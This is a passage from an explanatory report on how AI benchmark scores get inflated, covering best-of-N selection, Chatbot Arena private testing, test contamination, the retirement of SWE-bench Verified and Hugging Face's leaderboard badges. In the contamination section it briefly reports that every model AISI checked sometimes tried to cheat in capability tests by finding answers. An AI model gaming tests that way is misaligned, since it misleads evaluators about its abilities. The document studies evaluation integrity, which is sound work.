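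The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested V4 Pro on hacking, using its own tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. The results support CAISI's finding that V4 Pro is weak at hacking, although the short tasks put it five months behind instead of eight.

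*How far behind are open models?* suggests a way to reconcile the estimates. It measures how long open models took to reach each score that a closed model had already reached. The recent delay was four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private questions. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months roughly fits the public tests, and CAISI's eight months fits the private ones. The analysis could exaggerate the private gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them slightly, and because OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks.

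If that explanation is right, DeepSeek's choice of tests misled readers mainly because public tests in general make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Almost any developer who reports the usual public benchmarks would give the same impression, even without picking favourable ones.

### The best of several tries

Developers can also try several runs, prompts or versions of a model on a single benchmark and publish only the highest score. Statisticians can calculate how much this raises the reported score.

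Suppose that a developer obtains N independent scores with the same true value, each with normally distributed random error of standard deviation s. The chance that all N errors fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and averaging over it gives the expected gain:

s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

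where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The integral has to be computed numerically for most N:

| Number of scores, N | Expected gain of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Scores from single runs of GPQA Diamond had a standard deviation of about 3 points for the smallest DeepSeek model that Zhu and colleagues tested. A developer who ran the test ten times and published the best run would gain about 4.6 points on average without changing the model. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, and going from ten runs to 100 would add only another 3 points.

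Choosing among versions of a model is harder to judge, because some versions really are better. If the versions' true abilities have standard deviation t and the measurement errors have standard deviation s, the best of N observed scores exceeds the average by the factor in the table times √(t² + s²). On average, a share t²/(t² + s²) of that excess is real, and the rest is luck that will disappear in a new test. When t = s, half of the excess is real. The developer should publish a score from a new test of the chosen version, since the score used to select it is biased upward.

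### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence on this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B), where β is a model's strength. This formula resembles CAISI's, with an opponent in place of a task.

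*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish the score of only one. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. All of Meta's were active in March, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks.

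Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this could help. They report gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. By the formula above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of direct contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

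The researchers also tested this on the real Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete there, and they submitted two copies of its small model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

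Differences between the identical copies are due to luck alone. Their margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points each, so two copies would differ by about 12 points on average. A difference of 17 points is therefore not unusual. Picking the best of 27 identical copies would raise the score by about 22 points. The two larger models were 38 points apart, which fits the simulation's smaller figure better than its larger one, though a single pair is weak evidence. Part of that difference may also be real, since the two versions did better on different benchmarks.

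Private testing also lets developers collect the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much such data could help, they trained a small model on mixtures with different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

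The Arena's operators rejected much of the paper when it came out in April 2025. They argued that any developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair to the others if one developer submits more. They also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. They compared the simulation to complaining that Stephen Curry's basketball shooting percentage is inflated because he is the best of many players. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the Arena, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis.

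The basketball analogy is fair for the part of the gain that reflects real differences between versions, because users get a better model if Meta tests 27 versions and releases the best. It doesn't hold for the part due to luck, which the identical copies isolate. The Arena could remove that part by calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after its release. Singh and colleagues want a stronger rule that would require the Arena to permanently publish every score, including those from private tests.

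### Llama 4 Maverick

The defence that users get the best version holds only if the developer releases the version it tested. Meta did not do this with Llama 4 Maverick. At the model's release in April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put Maverick in second place. Its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which tended to write long, chatty answers full of emoji. A few days later, the Arena tested the version that Meta had put on Hugging Face for download, and it ranked 32nd.

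The score was real, and Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and they changed their rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

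Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, went further in a Financial Times interview published in January 2026. He said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. His account is neither first-hand nor disinterested, since he did not run the Llama team and had left to start his own company, but it fits what outsiders had seen on the Arena.

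Developers inflate a results table far more by picking the best version for each benchmark than by picking the best version overall. Suppose a developer has ten versions whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently on each of 20 benchmarks. If it reports all 20 scores from the version with the best average, it gains about 0.7 points per benchmark. If it reports the highest score any version got on each benchmark, it gains about 3 points per benchmark. No single version could produce that table, and anyone who reran the benchmarks on the released model would get lower scores on most of them.

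### How common selective reporting is

These cases show that selective reporting can change how a model appears to rank, but they come from a few famous companies. Nobody knows how often developers on hubs leave out bad results. When a model card omits a result, readers can't tell why. CAISI notes, for example, that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacked instructions or safeguards against misuse. Z.ai may never have run such tests, or it may have disliked the results.

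To check for selective reporting, researchers could list the benchmarks that each developer reported for one model but omitted for its successor, and then run those benchmarks on both models. If the successors improved less on the dropped benchmarks than on the ones developers kept, selective reporting would be a likely explanation. Researchers would have to exclude benchmarks on which the older model already had a nearly perfect score, since those leave little room for improvement, which is an innocent reason to drop them.

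A broader study could take a random sample of open-weight models and run a fixed set of benchmarks on each. With CAISI's ability model, researchers could estimate each model's ability twice, once from the tests its developer reported and once from public tests the developer left out. If developers chose tests without regard to results, the two estimates should agree on average. Researchers would need to compare private tests separately, or they would confuse selective reporting with whatever makes models do worse on questions they can't have seen. In CAISI's results, for example, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five public tests that DeepSeek left out and lost badly on the fifth, a hacking test, but it lost by 16 and 17 points on the two tests whose questions are not public.

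Neither study would reveal discarded runs or unreleased versions of a model. Only developers have complete records of those, but the Arena's operators have some. Without naming developers, the operators could publish the number of versions tested for each privately tested model that was released, along with the chosen version's private score and its score from votes cast after release. The average drop between the two scores would measure how much of the advantage was luck. If the drop for a single model had a standard error of 12 points, data on 50 models would be enough to estimate the average to within about 3.5 points either way.

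## Test questions in the training data

CAISI's successful rerun of GPQA Diamond on GLM-5.2 does not rule out that the model had memorised the answers. This is true of any successful rerun, so it is no reason to suspect Z.ai in particular. Unlike a typing error or a hidden bad run, which is a fault in what the developer publishes, contamination is in the model itself and therefore in every downloaded copy. The developer may not know about it.

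### How the questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to enter the training data is through copies posted online, because developers train language models on text from all over the web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the official file can still collect one of these copies.

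Sometimes the answers were public before the benchmark existed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the reports are on the web. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, since its problems and their fixes come from public software projects.

Test questions can also enter the training data through synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a language model. Developers often have a model reword existing texts or invent similar exercises in large numbers. If a test question is among the originals, the training data may contain many versions of it, none in the original wording.

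Developers can also tune a model towards a test without training on its questions. They might train it on practice questions in the same format, or keep whichever version scores best. Like contamination, this practice, known as benchmaxxing, raises a model's score more than its ability, although it is not contamination in the strict sense.

Angulo and colleagues count five routes and argue that keeping a test private blocks only the first, in which its questions are copied. The fifth occurs during the test, when a model finds the answers instead of working them out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in capability tests, so even an honest developer can publish an inflated score.

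### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to compare the test with the training data. A developer typically splits each test question into overlapping runs of words or characters, then removes any training text that contains one of them. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it built GPT-3. A 20-word question has eight such runs, and all of them include the tenth word, so the filter will miss a copy in which only that word has been changed.

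Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these filters miss. They studied Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes its training data. They used an embedding model to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They searched 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages.

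Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate of this kind, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. When the researchers ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported scores, even though Ai2 had filtered its data. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

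The definition of a duplicate is broad, though. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is an ordinary function that does this. A programmer could learn the same function from a textbook without cheating. The 100% figure for MBPP partly reflects how common the exercises are.

Outsiders can run this kind of search only on the few models whose training data is public. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is worse than other models, since Ai2's openness is what allowed them to find its duplicates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) audited six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, through their public services. Text matching flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and Reddy estimated that exposure had added 3 to 5 points. Without the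 training data, however, a text match can only suggest that a model could have seen a question.

### Marker strings

Benchmark creators can put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in each of a benchmark's files. Developers can then discard any document that contains the code. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, and a correct completion is strong evidence that the file was in the training data.

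Marking test files with a code works only if developers cooperate and the copies keep the code. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the code out, and so will a model that rewords the question. A model that can't complete the code may therefore still have been trained on the test.

### Getting the model to recite the test

A model's output may also show that it was trained on test questions, if it reproduces questions that were not in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested this on four recent base models, which have been through only the first and longest stage of training, before the developer teaches them to hold a conversation. Given a few solved questions followed by a new one, a base model answers the new one and then continues writing questions in the same format.

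The researchers let each model continue generating text and compared its output with the rest of the test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but didn't count paraphrases. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the coding test HumanEval.

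| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding), share recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), share recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), share recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Main (advanced science), share recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
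| Average with no credit for recited questions | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

Without credit for the recited questions, ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the bottom row may understate what the models would have scored without the leak, because they might have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE drops from 91.2 to 17.2. Those 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of questions that it did not recite, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. If it would have scored 86% on the whole test without the leak, the leak raised its score by about 5 points, not 74. The effect could be larger, since the model may also have seen the other questions without reciting them.

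Qin and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on test questions even if it recites none of them. A model can also produce a matching question without having trained on it. The sentences in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model that has read one can write the other. All four models "recited" about 13% of that test, and the researchers disregard those matches.

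Many developers never release a base model, so outsiders need other ways to test the finished one. Qin and colleagues also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks whose grading rules are hidden from the model. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no range given for each voice. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It could have learned the usual ranges from a textbook, but it also stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 cases while solving tasks, whereas the older Kimi K3 did so in only one. These counts are approximate because a language model judged what counted as a hidden rule.

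Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the signs that most detection methods rely on, while the score stays inflated.

### Rewriting the questions

Anyone who can query a model can check for contamination without access to the training data, by rewording the questions or changing the numbers and seeing whether the score falls. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch, with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test mixed into the training text. Up to about ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model scored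 approximately zero, like the models that had never seen the test.

Larger models can use memorised answers even when questions are reworded. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 groups of programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on a private record, so a model that had not seen the record could only guess. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the records for a different half of the tasks. Models scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose records they had seen. The advantage was 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to their structure. Checking for memorisation by comparing scores on the original and reworded tasks would therefore have missed nearly all of the advantage. The advantage may be a different size on real benchmarks, because Singh repeated each record 32 times in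 training and chose how strongly the training affected the model.

Rewriting test questions can also make it look as if a model has seen the originals when it hasn't, because the new questions may be harder. Qin and colleagues ran two models on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the originals may well explain part of these drops. To find out how much, someone would need to run both versions on a model that had certainly never seen the originals.

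### Freshly written twins

A twin test consists of entirely new questions that match an existing benchmark in style and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K that Zhang, Da and colleagues introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write its 1,205 problems without help from language models, and kept the problems private.

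GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM8K, is useful only if it is as hard as the original, so the researchers tried both on people. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was no harder and possibly a little easier.

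The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the original ones. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size. These models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for instance, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Gaps of a point or two mean little. For a model that scores about 80% on both tests, the standard error of the gap is

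√(0.8 × 0.2/1,319 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,205) ≈ 1.6 points,

so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 3 points. A twin of GPQA Diamond, with only 198 questions, would be much less sensitive.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K. Models more likely to produce it tended to have larger score drops on the twin test, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the body of the paper gives it as the correlation itself.) The square of 0.36 is 0.13, so this measure of memorisation accounts for only a small part of the differences between models. One model had a large drop but was not unusually likely to produce GSM8K text, perhaps because its training had rewarded the right kind of reasoning for those problems. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, but their scores barely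 dropped on the twin.

A twin can also miss inflation because it resembles the original. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and its score rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. Its score would also have risen on a twin of MuSR, so comparing the two tests would have revealed no gap. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles didn't change, but it was scoring close to chance on that set, so an improvement might not have shown. The researchers then repeated the experiment at a rate closer to what they had found in real data, with four reworded copies of each question per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half they had not seen than versions trained on clean data.

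### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty questions can reinforce each other. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its bug reports and tests from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark in February 2026.

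The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why the remaining problems were so hard, OpenAI selected 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Just over a third of the 138 had tests that could be passed only by writing the repair in one particular way. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. Almost a fifth had tests for features that the task description had not requested.

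About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly achieve.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a particular release of the software had added this setting. Knowledge of the published fix especially helps on such a problem, because skill alone is not enough to pass. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, though the model may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

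OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the published repair or details of the task's wording for some problems. Gemini reproduced one repair when given only the problem's ID and a request for the text. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the extent of the leak is unknown. OpenAI competes with two of the companies whose models it tested, but it also reported the problem in its own model and abandoned a benchmark it had helped to create.

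OpenAI also asked other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. DeepSeek still reported its score in April, and CAISI still runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but model cards rarely include such a warning. Ganhotra demanded an audit trail largely because of this episode.

### How often developers report a check

Few documents explain what the developer did about leaks. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports. Only two (5%) fully described the precautions against test questions in the training data, and another six mentioned the subject. None covered all five routes. System cards disclosed the least, perhaps because they cover dozens of tests in limited space.

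These rates are rough. The two readers gave the same grade for this item only 69% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was a weak 0.33. One of the study's authors settled their disagreements. A developer who had carefully checked some other benchmark, but not the first one in the document, got no credit. The sample is also weak evidence about the short model cards that accompany most uploads to a hub, where such checks are probably even rarer.

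A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is only modest reassurance, as Ai2's experience with ZebraLogic shows. It would be more useful to know which filter the developer used, how many questions it caught, and how the score changed without them. Angulo and colleagues propose a form that records the status of each route and accepts "unknown" as an answer. That seems sensible, since a company that fine-tunes someone else's model often cannot find out what was in the original training data.

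### How large the effect is

The best evidence that contamination may not matter much comes from the leading models of 2024. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Zhang and colleagues tested did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

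Some newer models also seem to have little contamination. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base lose only about 1.5 points when they get no credit for questions they can recite. The effect of contamination can also fade with further training. In experiments on small models by Schaeffer and colleagues, training on fresh text reduced the benefit of having seen the test, and commercial models train on far more text than those models did.

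School arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because strong models hardly need memorised answers to solve the problems. Memorised answers could raise scores much more on tests that the best models still find hard. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's held-out tests are consistent with this, but those tests also covered different skills. The evidence so far doesn't support a single correction for every score.

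To measure the effect properly, a benchmark's authors could write twice as many questions as they need, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. The random split should make the halves equally hard, apart from chance, which writing a second test separately can't guarantee. With 1,000 questions in each half and scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between a model's two scores would be about 1.8 percentage points. The authors could estimate any chance difference in difficulty from the scores of models that finished training before publication, and subtract it. They could also run open-weight models on their own computers, so that no developer received the secret questions.

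The gap between the halves would measure memory of particular questions. It would not detect benchmaxxing or the kind of gain that spread across MuSR, because both halves have the same style. Detecting those would require a third test on the same subject in a different format. If a new model improved on both halves but not on the third test, it would probably have learned the benchmark more than the subject.

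Even then, nobody could be sure how much of the improvement came from leaked material. The surest way to find out would be to train the same model twice, once with the leaked questions and their rewordings and once without them. Ai2 has published what is needed to do this with Olmo, so an outside group with enough computing power could run the experiment. For the largest commercial models, only the developer could run it, and it would have to pay for a second full training run to find out how much the leaked material had inflated its own scores.

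## What hubs and leaderboards check before they show a score

A site that ranks models can run the tests itself or accept scores that developers submit. Hugging Face has done both. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, testing open-weight models on its own computers. Since February 2026 it has offered Community Evals, which displays scores that developers and other users submit.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

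According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the leaderboard began when one of the company's teams tried to reproduce published results so it could compare several models, and found this nearly impossible. Developers had published scores without the code used to produce them, and had mostly used prompts or settings that gave their own models the best chance. The team therefore ran every model through one fixed version of EleutherAI's harness, on the same hardware and with the same questions in the same order. Anyone could submit a model, and Clémentine Fourrier, who leads evaluation work at Hugging Face, puts the total at 11,000 models over two years.

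The first big dispute was over the host's own scores. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in how programs decide which option a model has chosen. The original program, from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model gives some other word a higher probability. Stanford's HELM has the model write its answer and gives credit only for the right letter. EleutherAI's harness, in the version then in use, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

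| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B beat both LLaMA models under the harness and lost to both under the other two programs. The harness also narrowed the range of scores, lowering those of the strong models by up to 15 points and raising those of the two models close to random guessing by at least 7. Meta's published score was valid for the program Meta had used. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

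Other faults emerged later. On GSM8K, the harness treated a colon as the end of the answer, which cut off wordy models' answers and gave some models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01.AI, a score of zero. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had been rejecting correct answers to a mathematics test over their formatting. The average on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

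A host's scores can also be badly wrong. But because one organisation had run all the tests in the same way, it could correct thousands of scores at once when it found a fault. If a developer's own scoring code has the same fault, the error stays in the model card until somebody happens to rerun the test.

#### Flagging contaminated models

Hugging Face ran the tests itself, but this did not protect its leaderboard from models that had trained on the questions. In late 2023, models with about 7 billion parameters began to rank above models ten times their size. In a discussion on the site, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, users traced part of the rise to two public training datasets. Both contained questions from TruthfulQA, a leaderboard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

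One participant listed ten suspect models, found mainly by tracing the ancestry of entries in the top 20. Two turned out to have used a cleaned copy of the data or to descend from a model that had. Many of the others had become contaminated through merging, which combines the parameters of existing models into a new one. People merged the models at the top of the leaderboard, so a single contaminated model could inflate the scores of many descendants whose makers had never seen the training data. One user asked how to withdraw a merged model from the queue after learning that Hugging Face had flagged one of its parents.

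Hugging Face's staff ran a detection tool on the suspected models, confirmed contamination on at least TruthfulQA, flagged the models and began hiding flagged models by default. They declined to test the whole leaderboard because the tool needed the probabilities behind each model's output. The leaderboard had not saved these when it measured the scores, so staff would have had to run every model again. Instead they asked users to test suspicious models and report what they found, which left volunteers to do much of the work of identifying unreliable scores.

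#### The closure

Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests with six harder ones in 2024, partly because of contamination and partly because many models had reached human level on the old ones. It also let users vote on which models to test first, because the leaderboard ran on spare computing capacity and there were more submissions than it could handle. In March 2025 an employee who posts as burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement and recommended a list of leaderboards that other groups maintain. He thought sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model.

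A user replied that the recommended boards covered only the big providers' models, and that people who train their own now had nowhere to compare their models. The complaint is fair, because the Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated almost any model submitted to it, and its closure removed the main source of third-party results for small developers' fine-tuned models.

### Community Evals, step by step

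Under the new system Hugging Face runs no tests unless a user asks it to. A score reaches a leaderboard as follows.

1. The owner of a benchmark adds a file called eval.yaml to the benchmark's repository. It names the benchmark and its tasks, and can also fix the evaluation software, the prompt and the grader. The example for Humanity's Last Exam tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Hugging Face then has to put the benchmark on an approved list.
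2. The model's developer adds a file to a folder called .eval_results in the model's repository. Three values are enough: the benchmark, the task and the score.
3. The hub's software reads these files and displays the scores.
4. Anyone else can add a score through a pull request, which is a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or refuse. The score appears straight away, marked "community", and stays for as long as the request is open.
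5. The model's author can close the request, and the score disappears from the page.

Hugging Face describes the last step as a way to deal with disputed scores, but it leaves the decision to the developer, who has the most to lose. An outsider who reruns a test and gets 80 instead of 90 can post the lower score on the developer's page, and the developer can remove it. The repository's history records the removal, but few people choosing a model will check it. A model page without conflicting scores is therefore poor evidence that nobody has obtained one.

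By December 2026, benchmark maintainers could also hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance if they disputed its results. The models ranked below it then move up, and the hidden model's page no longer shows its scores on that benchmark. This could do a lot to improve accuracy, but only if the maintainer suspects a problem, and the three required values provide little evidence of one.

Hugging Face announced that reported results "need to align with the task definition" in eval.yaml, but it does not require developers to provide the information software would need to check this. For example, developers state whether the model had access to tools in an optional note. Kimi K3's scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools differ by 12.5 points, and a developer could report either score for the same task.

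#### What the badges mean

The hub attaches up to four badges to a score.

| Badge | Condition | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| verified | The entry has a valid token from a run on Hugging Face's computers, using the UK government's Inspect software | The test took place there and gave this score |
| community | The score comes from a pull request that is still open | The developer has neither accepted the score nor removed it |
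| source | The entry links to evaluation logs or an outside page | Where to look for evidence, which may just be the developer's own model card |
| leaderboard | The entry links to the benchmark | Where to find other models' scores |

Only the "verified" badge requires proof that the test ran on Hugging Face's machines. The proof is a cryptographic token from Hugging Face Jobs, a service that runs users' programs on those machines. Hugging Face's announcement said that verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", but a token shows only that one run produced the score. The developer can start that run, or start ten and submit the best. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes the "verified" field as showing whether a result "has been independently verified", which a token can't establish if the developer ordered the test.

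Developers may also be unable to earn the badge on some leaderboards. The condition for the badge mentions only Inspect, but each benchmark can name only one evaluation framework, and the documentation's example for AIME 2026 names MathArena's. A developer who follows that benchmark's specification therefore seems unable to earn the badge.

On EvalEval's Evaluation Cards site, "verified" has a different meaning. According to EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark*, organisations can get the mark if they submit results through their official Hugging Face account. The mark confirms who submitted a score, which helps against impostors and copying errors, but a developer can get it for a score that nobody else has checked. EvalEval's guides also describe a feature that is more helpful to a sceptic. If someone submits a result to both EvalEval and Hugging Face, the "source" badge on Hugging Face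 links to the full record of the run, including the generation settings and the harness version.

When Hugging Face launched Community Evals, it said the system would not fix training on the test, benchmarks that have become too easy, or the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. It hoped to expose "what is evaluated, how, when, and by whom".

### An audit of the official leaderboards

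Blanco's *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (2026) reports an audit in which VIDRAFT, a South Korean AI developer, collected every row of Hugging Face's official leaderboards on October 22, 2026. Of the 49 official benchmarks, 44 had scores, with 1,108 rows from 102 organisations. None of the rows was marked verified.

The optional notes on method helped somewhat, but developers did not always fill them in. VIDRAFT, whose models appear under the name FINAL-Bench, held first place on 11 of the boards and had filled in the notes for all 11. Other organisations held the remaining 33 first places and had left the notes blank for 16 of them, so those 16 top scores appeared with no information about temperature, sample size or how the developer had combined several attempts.

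VIDRAFT competes on the boards it audited, and its choice of measures favors it because all its own entries have notes. VIDRAFT (2026) calls the work a self-audit, not third-party verification. The counts are hard to bias, because anyone can download the same rows, including the "verified" and "notes" fields, through Hugging Face's public interface. The audit also includes findings unfavorable to VIDRAFT, whose 11 first places were as unverified as everyone else's and included four with leads of less than half a point. Some rows may have earned the badge since, but nobody seems to have published a later count.

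The total of zero has several possible explanations, none of which requires dishonesty. A verified run takes computing time, which can be considerable for a large model. Most developers have already run the test on their own machines, and running it again would not improve their rank because the leaderboard ranks verified and unverified scores together.

#### A lead of 0.12 points

On MMLU-Pro, VIDRAFT's model scored 88.12% and MiniMax-M2.1 came second with 88.00%. The test has 12,032 questions, so the lead is about 14 questions. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error of about 0.30 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.42 points (√2 × 0.30). The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.7 to +0.9 points, so either model could be better.

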